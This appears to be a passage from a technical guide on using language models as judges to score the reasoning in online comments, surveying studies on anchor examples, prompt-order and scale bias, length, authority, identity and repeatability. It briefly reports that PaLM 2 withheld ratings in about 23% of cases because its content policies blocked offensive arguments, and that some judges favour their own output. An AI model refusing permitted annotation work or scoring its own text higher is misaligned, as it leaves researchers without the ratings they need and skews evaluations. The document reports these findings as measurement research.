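Even careful scores reflect the rater's standpoint. In the bachelor's thesis *Leveraging Large Language Models for Classifying Subjective Arguments in Public Discourse*, Dobrinoiu (2024) had five annotators mark the premises in 50 contributions to a Dutch consultation on energy policy. They often disagreed. Llama 2 then did the same task with three worked examples. For all five annotators, its answers were closer to the annotator's own when the examples used that annotator's labels than when they used the majority's, though the difference was small (0.03 to 0.06 on a measure of text similarity that runs up to 1).

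If the shopkeeper scores the anchors for the car debate, the judge may therefore learn to treat one street's sales figures as enough evidence. Anchors scored by the parent would set a different standard. A site's operators should decide whose standard they want before they collect the scores.

A judge can also score its own anchors, as GPT-5.4 did for Lail and Markham. This may make its scores steadier, but it adds no information about what people think. Mukherjee and colleagues compared using human-rated examples in the prompt with using human ratings to rescale a judge's scores afterwards. For each criterion, they multiplied the scores by one number and added another, choosing both numbers to fit a set of rated answers. The table gives the correlations between human ratings and scores from Sarvam-M, a model designed for Indian languages.

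| Version of Sarvam-M | Use of human ratings at scoring time | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.106 |
| Original | Up to three examples in the prompt | 0.184 |
| Trained on human ratings and preferences | None | 0.136 |
| Trained on human ratings and preferences | Rescaling with 20 rated answers | 0.086 |
| Trained on human ratings and preferences | Rescaling with 160 rated answers | 0.144 |
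| Trained on human preferences | Three examples in the prompt | 0.184 |

Three scored examples raised the correlation more than rescaling based on 160 answers did. Part of the reason is that rescaling multiplies the scores on each criterion by a positive number and adds a constant, which leaves the order of the answers on that criterion unchanged. It can therefore raise the correlation only by adjusting the four criteria relative to one another, whereas examples can change which answer scores higher. Rescaling could still help when a judge ranks comments well but scores them all too low.

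The gain from examples also varied by model. The correlation rose from 0.124 to 0.166 for Gemma 3 and only from 0.011 to 0.019 for Aya Expanse. GPT-5.5 reached 0.123 without examples. Even the best of these models agreed only weakly with people.

### Copying, reasons and order

Examples can make a judge worse. In Dobrinoiu's experiment, a single example made Llama 2's answers less similar to those of all five annotators, and three examples made them less similar for four of the five. This was partly because the model copied the examples. With an example based on one annotator's labels, 25 of the model's answers repeated the example's. After Dobrinoiu removed the copied answers, one example did better than none for four annotators, but three examples still brought no general improvement.

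Llama 2 dates from 2023, and copying may be rarer in current models. But copying would be harder to spot in a scoring task, because a copied 2 looks like any other 2. One check is to score the same comments with and without examples and see whether one score is much more common when the examples are included.

Dobrinoiu also tested prompts that broke the task into steps and explained each example's answer. These brought the model closer to the annotators than plain examples did in only four of ten comparisons. The steps without examples helped for four of the five annotators, so the explanations don't seem to have added much for this model.

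Reasons are still worth including with the scored comments. If comment B appears as a 1 without an explanation, the judge might infer that long or polite comments score badly. A note that the comment says "experts agree" but names no expert makes the reason for the score clear. It also shows the judge the kind of explanation to write before its own score.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of example order. A cautious approach is to shuffle the examples between repeated runs, so that the same comment doesn't always come last before the text to be scored, and average the results.

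### When a number pulls the score

An anchor is supposed to influence the judge, but a number in the prompt can also bias scores toward itself, which is known as the anchoring effect. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used a wheel of fortune to demonstrate the effect in people. Participants who saw the wheel stop at 10 estimated that 25% of African countries were in the United Nations, while those who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%.

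Kapetanovic and colleagues tested how language models score an answer when the prompt includes an irrelevant earlier score. They wrote 20 tasks in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions, and had GPT-5.2 produce one competent answer for each. Eight other models scored these answers from 0 to 5, with 4.0 as the pass mark. In the first condition, the prompt contained only the task, answer and rubric. The second added that the answer was a revision. The third also added an attempt number and a "prior score", which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 3.99. The judges could not tell that this score was random. The researchers made 192,000 calls, and the table compares the third condition with the first.

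| Model | Average change in score | Change in share of answers that passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was distinguishable from zero for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. It averaged 0.05 points for code review and around 0.3 for each of the other kinds of task.

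Including a low earlier score in the prompt can affect the score a model gives, but the size of the earlier score does not always matter. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no added information, 4.80 when the prompt described the answer as a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt also included an attempt number and an earlier score. An earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. But on a summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's own score by about 0.27.

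The researchers tried two remedies on that summary, and neither reduced the drop. The total drop was 0.43 points without a remedy, 0.46 with an instruction to ignore earlier scores, and 0.63 when they asked for a step-by-step analysis. The instruction worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three compliance categories. A wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%, but with the instruction, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was present.

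These effect sizes don't apply to anchor examples. The prior score appeared to be a verdict on the same text, so a judge that relied on it had some reason to mark the text down. An anchor's score belongs to a different comment, which the judge can also read. The prior scores were also random and always below the pass mark, while a good set of anchors has carefully assigned scores from the whole scale. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test few-shot prompts, and they note that the attempt number, as well as the score, may have contributed to the drop.

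A test is still needed, because the experiment shows that a number in the prompt can move scores when the text stays the same, that the size of the shift varies greatly between models, and that telling the model to ignore the number may not work. The finding applies more directly when a site rescores an edited comment, so the old score should be left out of the new prompt. Scoring a whole thread in one conversation carries a related risk, because earlier scores stay in the context and may act as unintended anchors. Using a separate call for each comment avoids this.

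### Swapping one anchor

This illustration uses invented comments and expected scores, not data. Suppose the prompt for the reasons criterion contains comment A with a score of 2, B with a 1 and C with a 3. The judge then scores three new comments.

> **Comment D (invented).** Research shows that car-free centres thrive. I respect everyone who feels worried, but I hope we can be bold and welcome this change.

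> **Comment E (invented).** Rubbish plan. The number 4 bus stopped running in March, so people in Eastfield can't get in without a car.

> **Comment F (invented).** Ban cars now!

One could replace B with "Anyone with a brain knows this will finish off the shops," which also deserves a 1. One could instead keep B and raise A's score from 2 to 3, as the shopkeeper might.

| New comment | Original anchors | B replaced | A's score raised to 3 |
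|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | May rise towards 2 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 2 | May rise towards 3 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing B removes the only example of a courteous comment with a weak argument. The remaining example with a score of 1 is short and rude, so the judge may give D credit for its tone and its mention of research. E is also rude, but A still shows that a blunt comment with one specific fact earns a 2. F should stay at 0 because none of the anchors suggests that a bare claim counts as a reason.

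Raising A's score changes the standard for evidence. E, like A, offers one relevant fact, so its score should rise too, while B still keeps D's score low. The prompt would also have no example of a 2, and comments with a single good fact could score the same as comments that make a complete case.

A site could test whether a real judge behaves this way by scoring the same few hundred comments with each set of anchors. If scores changed mainly for polite, vague comments like D, the anchors would have changed what the judge counts as a reason. If scores rose instead for comments with one good fact, the anchors would have changed how much evidence the judge requires.

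## What shifts a score besides the argument

A judge is biased if something the rubric does not count systematically changes its scores. For example, Comment A makes the same argument whether the rubric lists its scale from 0 to 3 or from 3 to 0, so a judge whose score systematically changes with the order is biased. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines bias similarly, as systematically different scores for two texts that differ only in surface features that don't affect their meaning.

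The standard test is to change one feature, keep everything else the same and score both versions. *Inside the Unfair Judge* tests the effect of length by having a language model add a few explanatory or transitional phrases to a text without changing its meaning. It tests the effect of authority by having the model insert a plausible academic citation.

Two scores can also differ by chance. In the earlier example of repeated scoring, a ten-run average had a typical error of 0.20, so the difference between two such averages has a typical error of 0.20 × √2, or about 0.28. A change of 0.3 in one comment's score is therefore weak evidence of bias. Averaged over 100 comments with the same variation, the difference has a typical error of about 0.03, so a change of 0.3 would be clear evidence of bias.

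### The layout of the rubric

Three studies changed the layout of the scoring prompt but not the text being scored. The texts were chatbot answers, news summaries and stories, so the effects may be larger or smaller for online comments.

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took a rubric that listed the scale points from 1 to 5 and changed either the order of the list or the labels, keeping the descriptions the same. The table shows how many of 2,780 scores changed.

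| Judge | Listed from 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters (E to A) | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| Mistral Small | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% |

When GPT-4o's score changed, it usually changed by one point. Some of these scores would have changed anyway, because judges don't always give the same score twice, even at a temperature of 0. The table doesn't correct for this.

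GPT-4o's scores matched human ratings about as well with the new layouts as with the original. The Spearman correlation was 0.567 with the original layout and between 0.563 and 0.595 with the others. Li and colleagues recommend unconventional layouts, such as letters or a list that starts with the top score, but the gains depend on the model. On these texts, letters improved DeepSeek-V3's correlation with human ratings and slightly lowered GPT-4o's. Keeping the same layout matters more, because a site that changes its layout halfway through the year can no longer compare scores from before and after the change.

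Adding a reference answer with a score of 5 had a larger effect, changing 45.5% of GPT-4o's scores. Reference answers that scored between 1 and 4 moved the scores of DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models closer to the reference's own score, while a reference with full marks gave some of the best agreement with people. This is a reason to avoid a prompt whose only anchor example has a middling score, even though comments have no equivalent of a single correct answer, since many different comments can deserve a 3 for the reasons they give.

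Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, looked for the cause of the order effect. A judge that picks a score from a list is answering a multiple-choice question, and it may favour options in certain positions. To separate the effect of position from that of the score, the researchers rotated the list until every score had appeared equally often in every position. For the worked rubric's reasons scale, eight orders would achieve this: 0123, 1230, 2301, 3012, 3210, 2103, 1032 and 0321. Their own five-point scale needed ten. Across those ten orders, a judge without position bias would choose each position 20% of the time.

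When scoring news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time. For most of the six models, position bias was smallest on scales with three or five points and larger on scales with two or nine.

Xu and colleagues also tried changing the prompt. The table compares the strength of the position bias with its strength under the standard prompt.

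| Change to the prompt | Position bias compared with the standard prompt |
|---|---|
| Rubric written as prose instead of a list | 121% |
| Instruction to ignore the order | 99% |
| Second score after seeing the first | 94% |
| Step-by-step check | 92% |
| Two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale | 66% |

Telling the model to ignore the order had almost no effect. Reference points at both ends of the scale helped most, which is another reason to use anchor examples from its full range.

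A more dependable remedy is to shuffle the order of the scale points between runs and average the scores. For judges that benefited, averaging over three different orders gave about two-thirds as much improvement in correlation with people's scores as averaging over ten, and five orders gave about 85% as much. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Running the same order ten times at a temperature of 0 gave only 8% of the improvement from ten different orders. The gains depended on the judge's initial bias. On news summaries, averaging over ten orders raised the correlation by 0.083 for GPT-OSS-20B but by only 0.018 for GPT-OSS-120B.

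Even a small bias can change a ranking. Xu and colleagues ranked four responses to each prompt twice, first using scores averaged over different orders and then using scores from a fixed order. The top response changed for 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the model and the dataset. With GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, it changed for 21% to 38%. A news site that highlights one comment per thread could therefore highlight a different one after a cosmetic change to its rubric.

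The order of the criteria also affects scores when one prompt asks for several. Xu and colleagues moved each criterion through every position and compared its average score in the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions. The gap averaged between 0.21 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale, and the largest was 0.80. Scoring each criterion in a separate call, as in the worked rubric, removes this problem.

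### The direction of the scale

Reversing a list leaves 5 as the best score. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead reversed what the numbers meant, so that 1 stood for excellent and 5 for poor. They then subtracted each new score from 6 to convert it back to the original scale. After this conversion, a judge that follows the descriptions should give the same result as before.

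They also had each judge score the same texts twice with the normal scale, to find out how often it agreed with itself. The effect of reversal is the difference between the two rates of agreement:

effect of reversal = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a reversed run

The table shows results for news summaries.

| Judge | Two normal runs | Normal and reversed | Difference (percentage points) |
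|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 |

After the reversal, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 both matched their original scores about 80% of the time, so without the repeated run they would look equally robust. In that run, Gemma almost always repeated its original scores, so nearly all of its disagreement comes from the reversal. GPT-5.4 would have changed many of its scores even without the reversal.

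Reversal reduced agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and dataset, and by more than two percentage points in 30. Most judges were affected least when they checked whether a summary matched its source article, and more when they rated coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that scores are more stable when the judge can check a criterion against something outside the text, but GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern. If the hypothesis holds for comments, a judge should be more consistent on whether the proposal exempts ambulances than on what would convince a "fair reader".

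Averaging the normal and reversed scores raised the correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, by at most 0.04. Some of that gain may come just from averaging two scores, which breaks ties. Scoring each comment twice also doubles the cost. Most sites need only use higher numbers for better arguments on every criterion.

### Length and polish

Comment B is more than twice as long as A or C. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested whether extra words help by adding the same harmless, generic text to chatbot answers and having judges compare pairs. The verbosity bias they measured was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. The stronger MiniMax models were much less sensitive to the padding but still affected by it, with a bias of about 0.13.

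Padding a text to test whether a judge prefers length usually also makes the text worse, so a penalty for filler may mask that preference. *Judging the Judges* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its lengthened texts and partly addresses it by also shortening texts. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges gave longer texts higher scores on every dimension, but a simple correlation between length and score may overstate the preference for length, because longer texts may also say more.

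*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) comes closer to isolating length because it uses passages rewritten without changing their meaning. Open-weight models graded how relevant each passage was to a search query. The grades shifted with length but hardly at all with sentence structure. Repeating words from the query also strongly affected the grades. A comment that borrows phrases from the council's proposal might likewise be scored as more relevant, although that would need its own test.

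Formatting can matter as much as wording. *Judging the Judges* compared plain prose with the same kind of text formatted in Markdown, a simple code for headings, bold type and bullet points. Four of its five model judges preferred the formatted version between 73% and 97% of the time. People preferred it 57% of the time, but that figure comes from only two annotators and 30 pairs. A site can avoid the problem by stripping the formatting before scoring.

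None of these tests used arguments. They make it likely that length and formatting affect argument scores too, but they don't show by how much.

### Confidence and cited authority

Language models tend to give higher scores to writers who sound sure of themselves. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) compared confident and hedged answers to job interview questions. Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged answers 2.610, and every model scored the confident ones higher. Three methods of reducing the bias narrowed the gap overall, but some models remained as biased or became more so.

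*Style over Substance?* (2026) found a similar preference in longer argumentative texts. The researchers rewrote scientific papers in more or less confident language without changing the content, then had language models review them. The models clearly preferred the confident versions, and the difference could turn a rejection into an acceptance.

This preference can conflict with a rubric for logic. "The closure may cost shops some visitors" is a weaker claim than "the closure will ruin every shop", so it needs less evidence. The Mill Street figure gives the first claim considerable support but is far from enough to establish the second. A judge that penalises the word "may" therefore gives the better argument a lower score. A test for this preference has to account for the fact that adding or removing a hedge can change the claim itself.

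Appeals to authority have a similar effect. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which such appeals raised judges' scores even when the prompt warned against this. The paper itself tests judges that can gather evidence with software tools. In one experiment, a judge checked whether a program had moved a database correctly and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. But the prompt contained a false warning from an "expert", and the judge failed the program with a score of 0.70. Without the warning, the score was 0.99.

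That warning judged the work itself, whereas the experts in comment B support the comment's claims. A moderator's flag shown to the judge along with the comment would be a closer parallel. Flags, vote counts and "top commenter" badges therefore don't belong in the prompt, for the same reason that an earlier score doesn't.

### Politeness and language

B is also the politest of the three comments, and it is unclear whether that would raise its score for reasons. No controlled test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have changed only the politeness of an argument and rescored it. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) instead varied the tone of the instructions to the judge across five levels, and found that the tone changed how severely the judge graded.

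There is more evidence about writing in a second language. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), native speakers and six language models rated Japanese texts without any information about the writers. The native speakers rated non-native writing lower on all three dimensions, with the largest gap on fluency. The models did the same, but they penalized non-native writing less than the native speakers did on the most social dimension. Hiding a writer's name would not prevent this bias, because the writing itself triggers it.

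Other studies compare groups of writers, which makes bias harder to identify. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) points out that test-takers with different first languages also differ in how well they write English. A gap in their average scores may therefore be accurate. Only a comparison of writers at the same level of proficiency can reveal bias.

The subject of the test matters as well. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (2025) found no added bias against English learners in short science answers when the scoring model had enough training data. Those answers depend less on language than essays do, and the scoring models were trained on human grades rather than prompted.

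On a multilingual site, the language of a comment can shift its score too. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found systematic differences between languages that were consistent across models, with higher scores for languages that have less training data. A Swahili speaker might therefore get a higher score by writing in Swahili and a lower one by writing in imperfect English, so a site that ranks comments in both languages together should check for both effects.

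There seems to be no recent controlled test of how models grade arguments written in dialects such as African American or Singaporean English. The nearest evidence comes from *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), which tested whether models answer questions less accurately when people ask them in these dialects, but did not have models grade texts written in them.

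### The author's identity

The most relevant test of whether a speaker's identity affects the score comes from *Argument Quality Annotation and Gender Bias Detection in Financial Communication* (Al Rebdawi and Alhamzeh, 2025). Three models scored 2,184 arguments from the earnings calls of Apple, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft, then scored them again with the arguments attributed to a female or male company representative. The table shows the average size of the change in score, on a scale from 0 to 2.

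| Judge | Strength, woman | Strength, man | Persuasiveness, woman | Persuasiveness, man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

These figures count increases and decreases alike, so they don't show which gender did better. Most scores stayed the same. Most of the changes in Gemma 2's scores for men were increases.

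The experiment shows that a hostile prompt can change argument scores, but it doesn't isolate the effect of gender. The second prompt also contained a prejudiced sentence and a different general instruction to the model, and the researchers chose its wording because it had produced more biased answers in a trial. A test of what happens on an ordinary site would change only the name above the comment, and no such test on arguments seems to exist for current models.

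*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how far four models agreed with 4,800 statements, first without a source and then under nine different attributions. Agreement fell when the prompt attributed a statement to "a person from China". A model can disagree with an argument and still rate it as well made, so this result doesn't directly apply to quality scores. It is still a good reason to leave names, nationalities and profile pictures out of the prompt, since doing so has no drawback.

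Writers also reveal who they are in the comment itself. "As a paramedic, I can tell you the side streets are too narrow" draws on relevant experience, and removing the first three words would weaken the argument. If the writer had said "as a mother of three" instead, the comment should get the same score for its reasons as it would with no description.

### The side the comment takes

A site that scores political comments needs to know whether its judge favours one side. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 or earlier on questions that divide people, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste and political controversies. Each model wrote an answer of up to 100 words for each side of a question. Another copy of the same model then scored the two answers separately, from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted how often the scores were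 equal.

On controversial questions, models acting as judges took sides more often than they did when asked for their own view with "debatable" as an option. Scoring the answers separately still produced more ties than asking which was better. The models' explanations suggest this was because they paid more attention to reasoning and presentation than to the position, and often gave equal scores when both answers were well written. When the answers were just "yes" or "no", both got very low scores.

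Radharapu and colleagues did not match the two answers for quality, so unequal scores don't prove political bias. One answer may have been better, and a model might write better for one side than for the other. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models were more persuasive when they argued in line with their prior beliefs, although a language-model judge rated the arguments they made against those beliefs as clearer and better supported.

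*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) used arguments that earlier researchers had classed as strong or weak. The models' ratings often failed to reflect this difference. In another experiment, every model rated the same arguments for and against a policy, but the gap between the two sides' ratings varied widely from model to model. Two sites that use different models as judges could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which side argues better.

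*IssueBench* (2025) found that models' writing was closer to the views of Democratic voters than Republican voters on 17 of 20 American political issues. This doesn't show how models grade arguments, because a model could lean this way when it writes and still grade evenly, or write evenly and grade with a lean.

A direct test would use mirrored comments. The mirror image of comment A might read:

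> **Comment A, mirrored (invented).** Good idea. They trialled this on Mill Street and shop visits rose 12%. Why not do it to the whole centre?

Both versions generalise from one street, so both deserve a 2 for reasons. If the judge consistently gave the mirrored version a 3, the higher score might reflect a bias towards the closure. It might also reflect a judgement about the evidence, that a rise in visits is more plausible than a fall. Repeating the test with many proposals, streets and figures would help distinguish these explanations. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with real comments.

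### Signs of machine writing

Many people now draft or polish their comments with a language model, and a model scoring those comments may favour them. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that language models reviewing scientific papers preferred papers written by language models. Those papers were shorter than the human ones, so a bias toward longer text can't explain the preference. But they also differed in content, which may partly explain it.

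*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) kept the content closer to constant by having a model rewrite human documents. A judge grading relevance to a search query did not score the rewritten versions noticeably higher than the originals. Relevance leaves less room for style than overall quality does, so the two studies, neither of which tested arguments, don't contradict each other.

Some judges also favour their own output. *Play Favorites* found strong self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet after controlling for length, while Llama 3 8B rated its own texts lower than expected. Commenters who write with the same model the site uses for scoring could therefore have a small advantage over people who write their own comments.

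A label can change a score even when the text stays the same. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), a judge scored the same material 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when the label named the judge itself as the source. The direction of the effect varies by model. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Claude scored a text about chess 0.77 points higher when the label named a rival model, though the experiment used only four texts. Warnings such as "possibly AI-generated" are also labels, so they are best kept from the judge too.

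### Spill-over between criteria

A fluent comment may also score higher on relevance or logic, even if the rubric scores each separately. *LLM Judges as Raters* defines this halo effect as correlation between a rater's scores beyond what the writers' real abilities explain. People who write clearly often reason well too, so correlated scores alone are not evidence of bias.

Rescoring an altered text avoids the problem. If someone adds grammatical mistakes to a comment without obscuring its argument, the score for language should fall and the score for reasons should stay the same. The Japanese study found something close to spill-over, since non-native writing lowered ratings of the writer's competence and warmth as well as fluency. But its raters gave their impressions of people and did not score the logic of an argument.

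Separate calls prevent the score for one criterion from influencing the next, but the judge still reads the same fluent text each time. The prompt can also list what to ignore. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), the judge prompt for relevance excludes fluency, style, length, formatting, confidence and polish, and the prompt for fluency adds that informal wording is not a defect. Such exclusions also make the criterion clearer to human readers, but a site should check that they work, because Xu and colleagues found that an instruction to ignore the order did little.

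### Bias or quality

Whether a feature of a comment biases its score depends on the criterion. Clarity is part of effectiveness, so a judge scoring effectiveness should reward it. A judge scoring cogency should ignore clarity unless the writing is so unclear that a reader can't tell what reason the comment gives.

| Feature | Can fairly affect the score | Should not affect a score for reasons |
|---|---|---|
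| Length | Extra words add a relevant reason | Extra words repeat or decorate |
| Confidence | The claim becomes stronger or weaker | Only the tone changes |
| Authority | A named source makes a premise checkable | An unnamed expert endorses it |
| Politeness | The criterion is respect or effectiveness | The criterion is logic |
| Grammar | Mistakes hide the meaning | Mistakes are only noticeable |
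| Identity | It gives the writer relevant knowledge | It has no bearing on the claim |

Wachsmuth and colleagues include correct language in their definition of clarity, so a site that scores clarity this way will mark down many second-language writers, even if its judge is perfectly consistent. Those lower scores could be unfair even though they wouldn't count as bias under the rubric. To avoid this, the site would have to change the criterion, perhaps by asking only whether a reader can understand the comment.

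### Testing comments B and C

Under the worked rubric, B scores 1 for reasons and C scores 3. These altered versions should get the same scores, as long as the judge can see the proposal.

| Version | Text or change | Feature under test | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, short | "Experts agree that closing the centre benefits everyone there, and that shops adapt and do well. Close it." | Length and courtesy | 1 |
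| B, no experts | The original without "experts agree that" | Authority | 1 |
| C, plain | "The worry about heart attacks is mistaken, because the proposal exempts ambulances." | Sarcasm | 3 |
| C, second language | "Worry about heart attack is mistake, because proposal exempt ambulance." | Grammar | 3 |
| C, courteous | "I understand the worry about heart attacks, but it is mistaken, because the proposal exempts ambulances." | Courtesy | 3 |

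The plain version of C is the right baseline for the second-language and courteous versions, since each makes a single change to it. The short version of B reduces length and removes courtesy at the same time. If it scores lower than the original, a further version could replace the courteous sentences with neutral ones of the same length to show which change lowered the score.

If the original C gets a 0 and the plain version a 3, the judge has probably taken the sarcasm literally. This is an error, because the rubric requires scoring what the writer means. Such a judge would be unfair to sarcastic commenters even if it didn't lower scores for sarcasm it recognised.

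Two comments can only illustrate the method. A site would need a few hundred real comments, and someone would have to check that each altered version still makes the same argument. It also helps to have people score both versions without knowing which is the original. If polite wording raises their scores too, the judge could agree with them perfectly and still be biased.

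## Repeatability and agreement between models

The same comment may get a different score if a site reruns the model, changes the prompt slightly or switches to another model. The site can test for all three effects without collecting human ratings.

Such tests can show that a score is unreliable, but not that it is correct. Suppose a judge gives comment B's reasons a 3 in every run and with every wording of the prompt, and two other models also give them a 3. Under the worked rubric, they should get a 1. All three models could make this error if they scored courtesy as if it were argument.

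Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured all three kinds of change on the same texts. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 hard coding and maths prompts and judged each comparison a win, a loss or a tie. Yorke then repeated the comparisons with the same prompt at a temperature of 0, with different instructions, or with a different judge.

| Change | Outcomes that changed | Size of change in average score (0 to 100) |
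|---|---|---|
| None (same judge and prompt) | 21.2% | about 1 |
| Criteria that put accuracy first | 26.9% | 0.5 |
| Verdict without reasoning, and fewer instructions | 41.6% | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 35.0% | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 38.3% | 0.2 |

Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini changed more than a third of the individual outcomes but hardly moved the average, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Two judges could therefore give a thread the same average score and still disagree about which comments to hide. Reruns mostly affected close calls, changing 43.4% of outcomes that had been exact ties but only about 5% of the clearest ones.

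When GPT-4.1 gave its verdict without reasoning, a rerun changed only 5.6% of outcomes. However, it also called a tie on 43.5% of prompts, compared with 18.5% with reasoning, so the more repeatable verdicts were not necessarily better.

### An early test on arguments

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) tested the repeatability of models' argument ratings. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rated the arguments in the Dagstuhl corpus from 1 to 3 on all 15 dimensions, at a temperature of 0.3. The prompts used either the experts' definitions or simplified ones written for students, each with and without a request for an explanation. The table shows alpha across three runs of the same prompt.

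| | Simplified definitions | Expert definitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, score only | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3.5, with explanation | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| PaLM 2, score only | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| PaLM 2, with explanation | 0.76 | 0.78 |

These figures are far above the human experts' alpha of 0.40, but the comparison is uneven because the three runs share a model and instructions, while the experts have different points of view. The paper treats each run as a separate annotator but acknowledges that nobody has shown repeated runs to be a fair substitute for different annotators. PaLM 2 gave no rating in about 23% of cases, mostly because its content policies blocked offensive or graphic arguments.

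Agreement with people was lower and varied widely between dimensions. PaLM 2 reached the highest alpha, 0.71, for appropriateness and global relevance. For credibility, alpha ranged from 0.08 to 0.62, depending on the model, the prompt and the group of people.

On local and global sufficiency, GPT-3.5 disagreed systematically with the experts, which normally means an alpha below 0. A judge can get such a result by consistently scoring too high. If experts gave 100 arguments a 1 and a model gave every one of them a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though the model's scores never varied. Something similar may have happened here, since the experts rated most arguments low for global sufficiency and GPT-3.5 tended to give middle or high ratings.

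All these comparisons with people used only arguments to which the three experts, or the three students, had given the same rating. The experts agreed unanimously on appropriateness for 53 of the 304 arguments and on global sufficiency for 136. Excluding the other arguments removes much of the noise in the human ratings, but it also removes the hardest cases. Suppose a model matches the experts on 80% of 130 unanimous arguments and matches their majority on 50% of the other 170. The study would report 80% agreement, but agreement across all 300 arguments would be 63%.

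The 0.71 can't be compared with the experts' 0.40 either, because the experts by definition agreed perfectly on the arguments where they were unanimous.

The researchers also recalculated alpha with PaLM 2's ratings added to the experts'. Adding one PaLM 2 rating lowered alpha from 0.40 to 0.37, while adding five raised it to 0.50. The paper takes the increase as a sign that PaLM 2 is a valuable extra annotator. But with three experts and five model ratings, 10 of the 28 possible pairs of raters consist of two PaLM 2 runs, which tend to agree closely and so raise alpha. The drop after adding one rating is more informative, and it suggests that PaLM 2 agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another.

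### Repeat runs in later models

Later models do not always give consistent judgments across runs. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had models judge chatbot answers three times and found an alpha of 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. For arguments from company earnings calls, Al Rebdawi and Alhamzeh found that agreement between runs fell for every model when they raised the temperature to 0.7.

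Lowering the temperature makes a model's scores more consistent but doesn't make it better at recognising a good argument. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Olmo2-7B gave identical answers in three runs to all 13,952 comparisons on each dimension, yet its scores had almost no correlation with people's. Several other models' answers were also identical across runs. This is surprising at the study's temperature of 1, though a software setting such as a fixed random seed might explain it. Mistral-22B's answers varied widely between runs, with an alpha of at most 0.16, and its scores had no useful correlation with people's.

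### Replacing the judge

A site might switch to a larger model to get better scores. Yang and colleagues compared a very small Qwen3 model with one almost 20 times its size on four sets of texts.

| Texts | Accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately tricky pairs of answers (LLMBar) | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| General pairs of answers (PandaLM) | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Pairs from public chatbot comparisons (Arena) | 62.5% | 68.8% |
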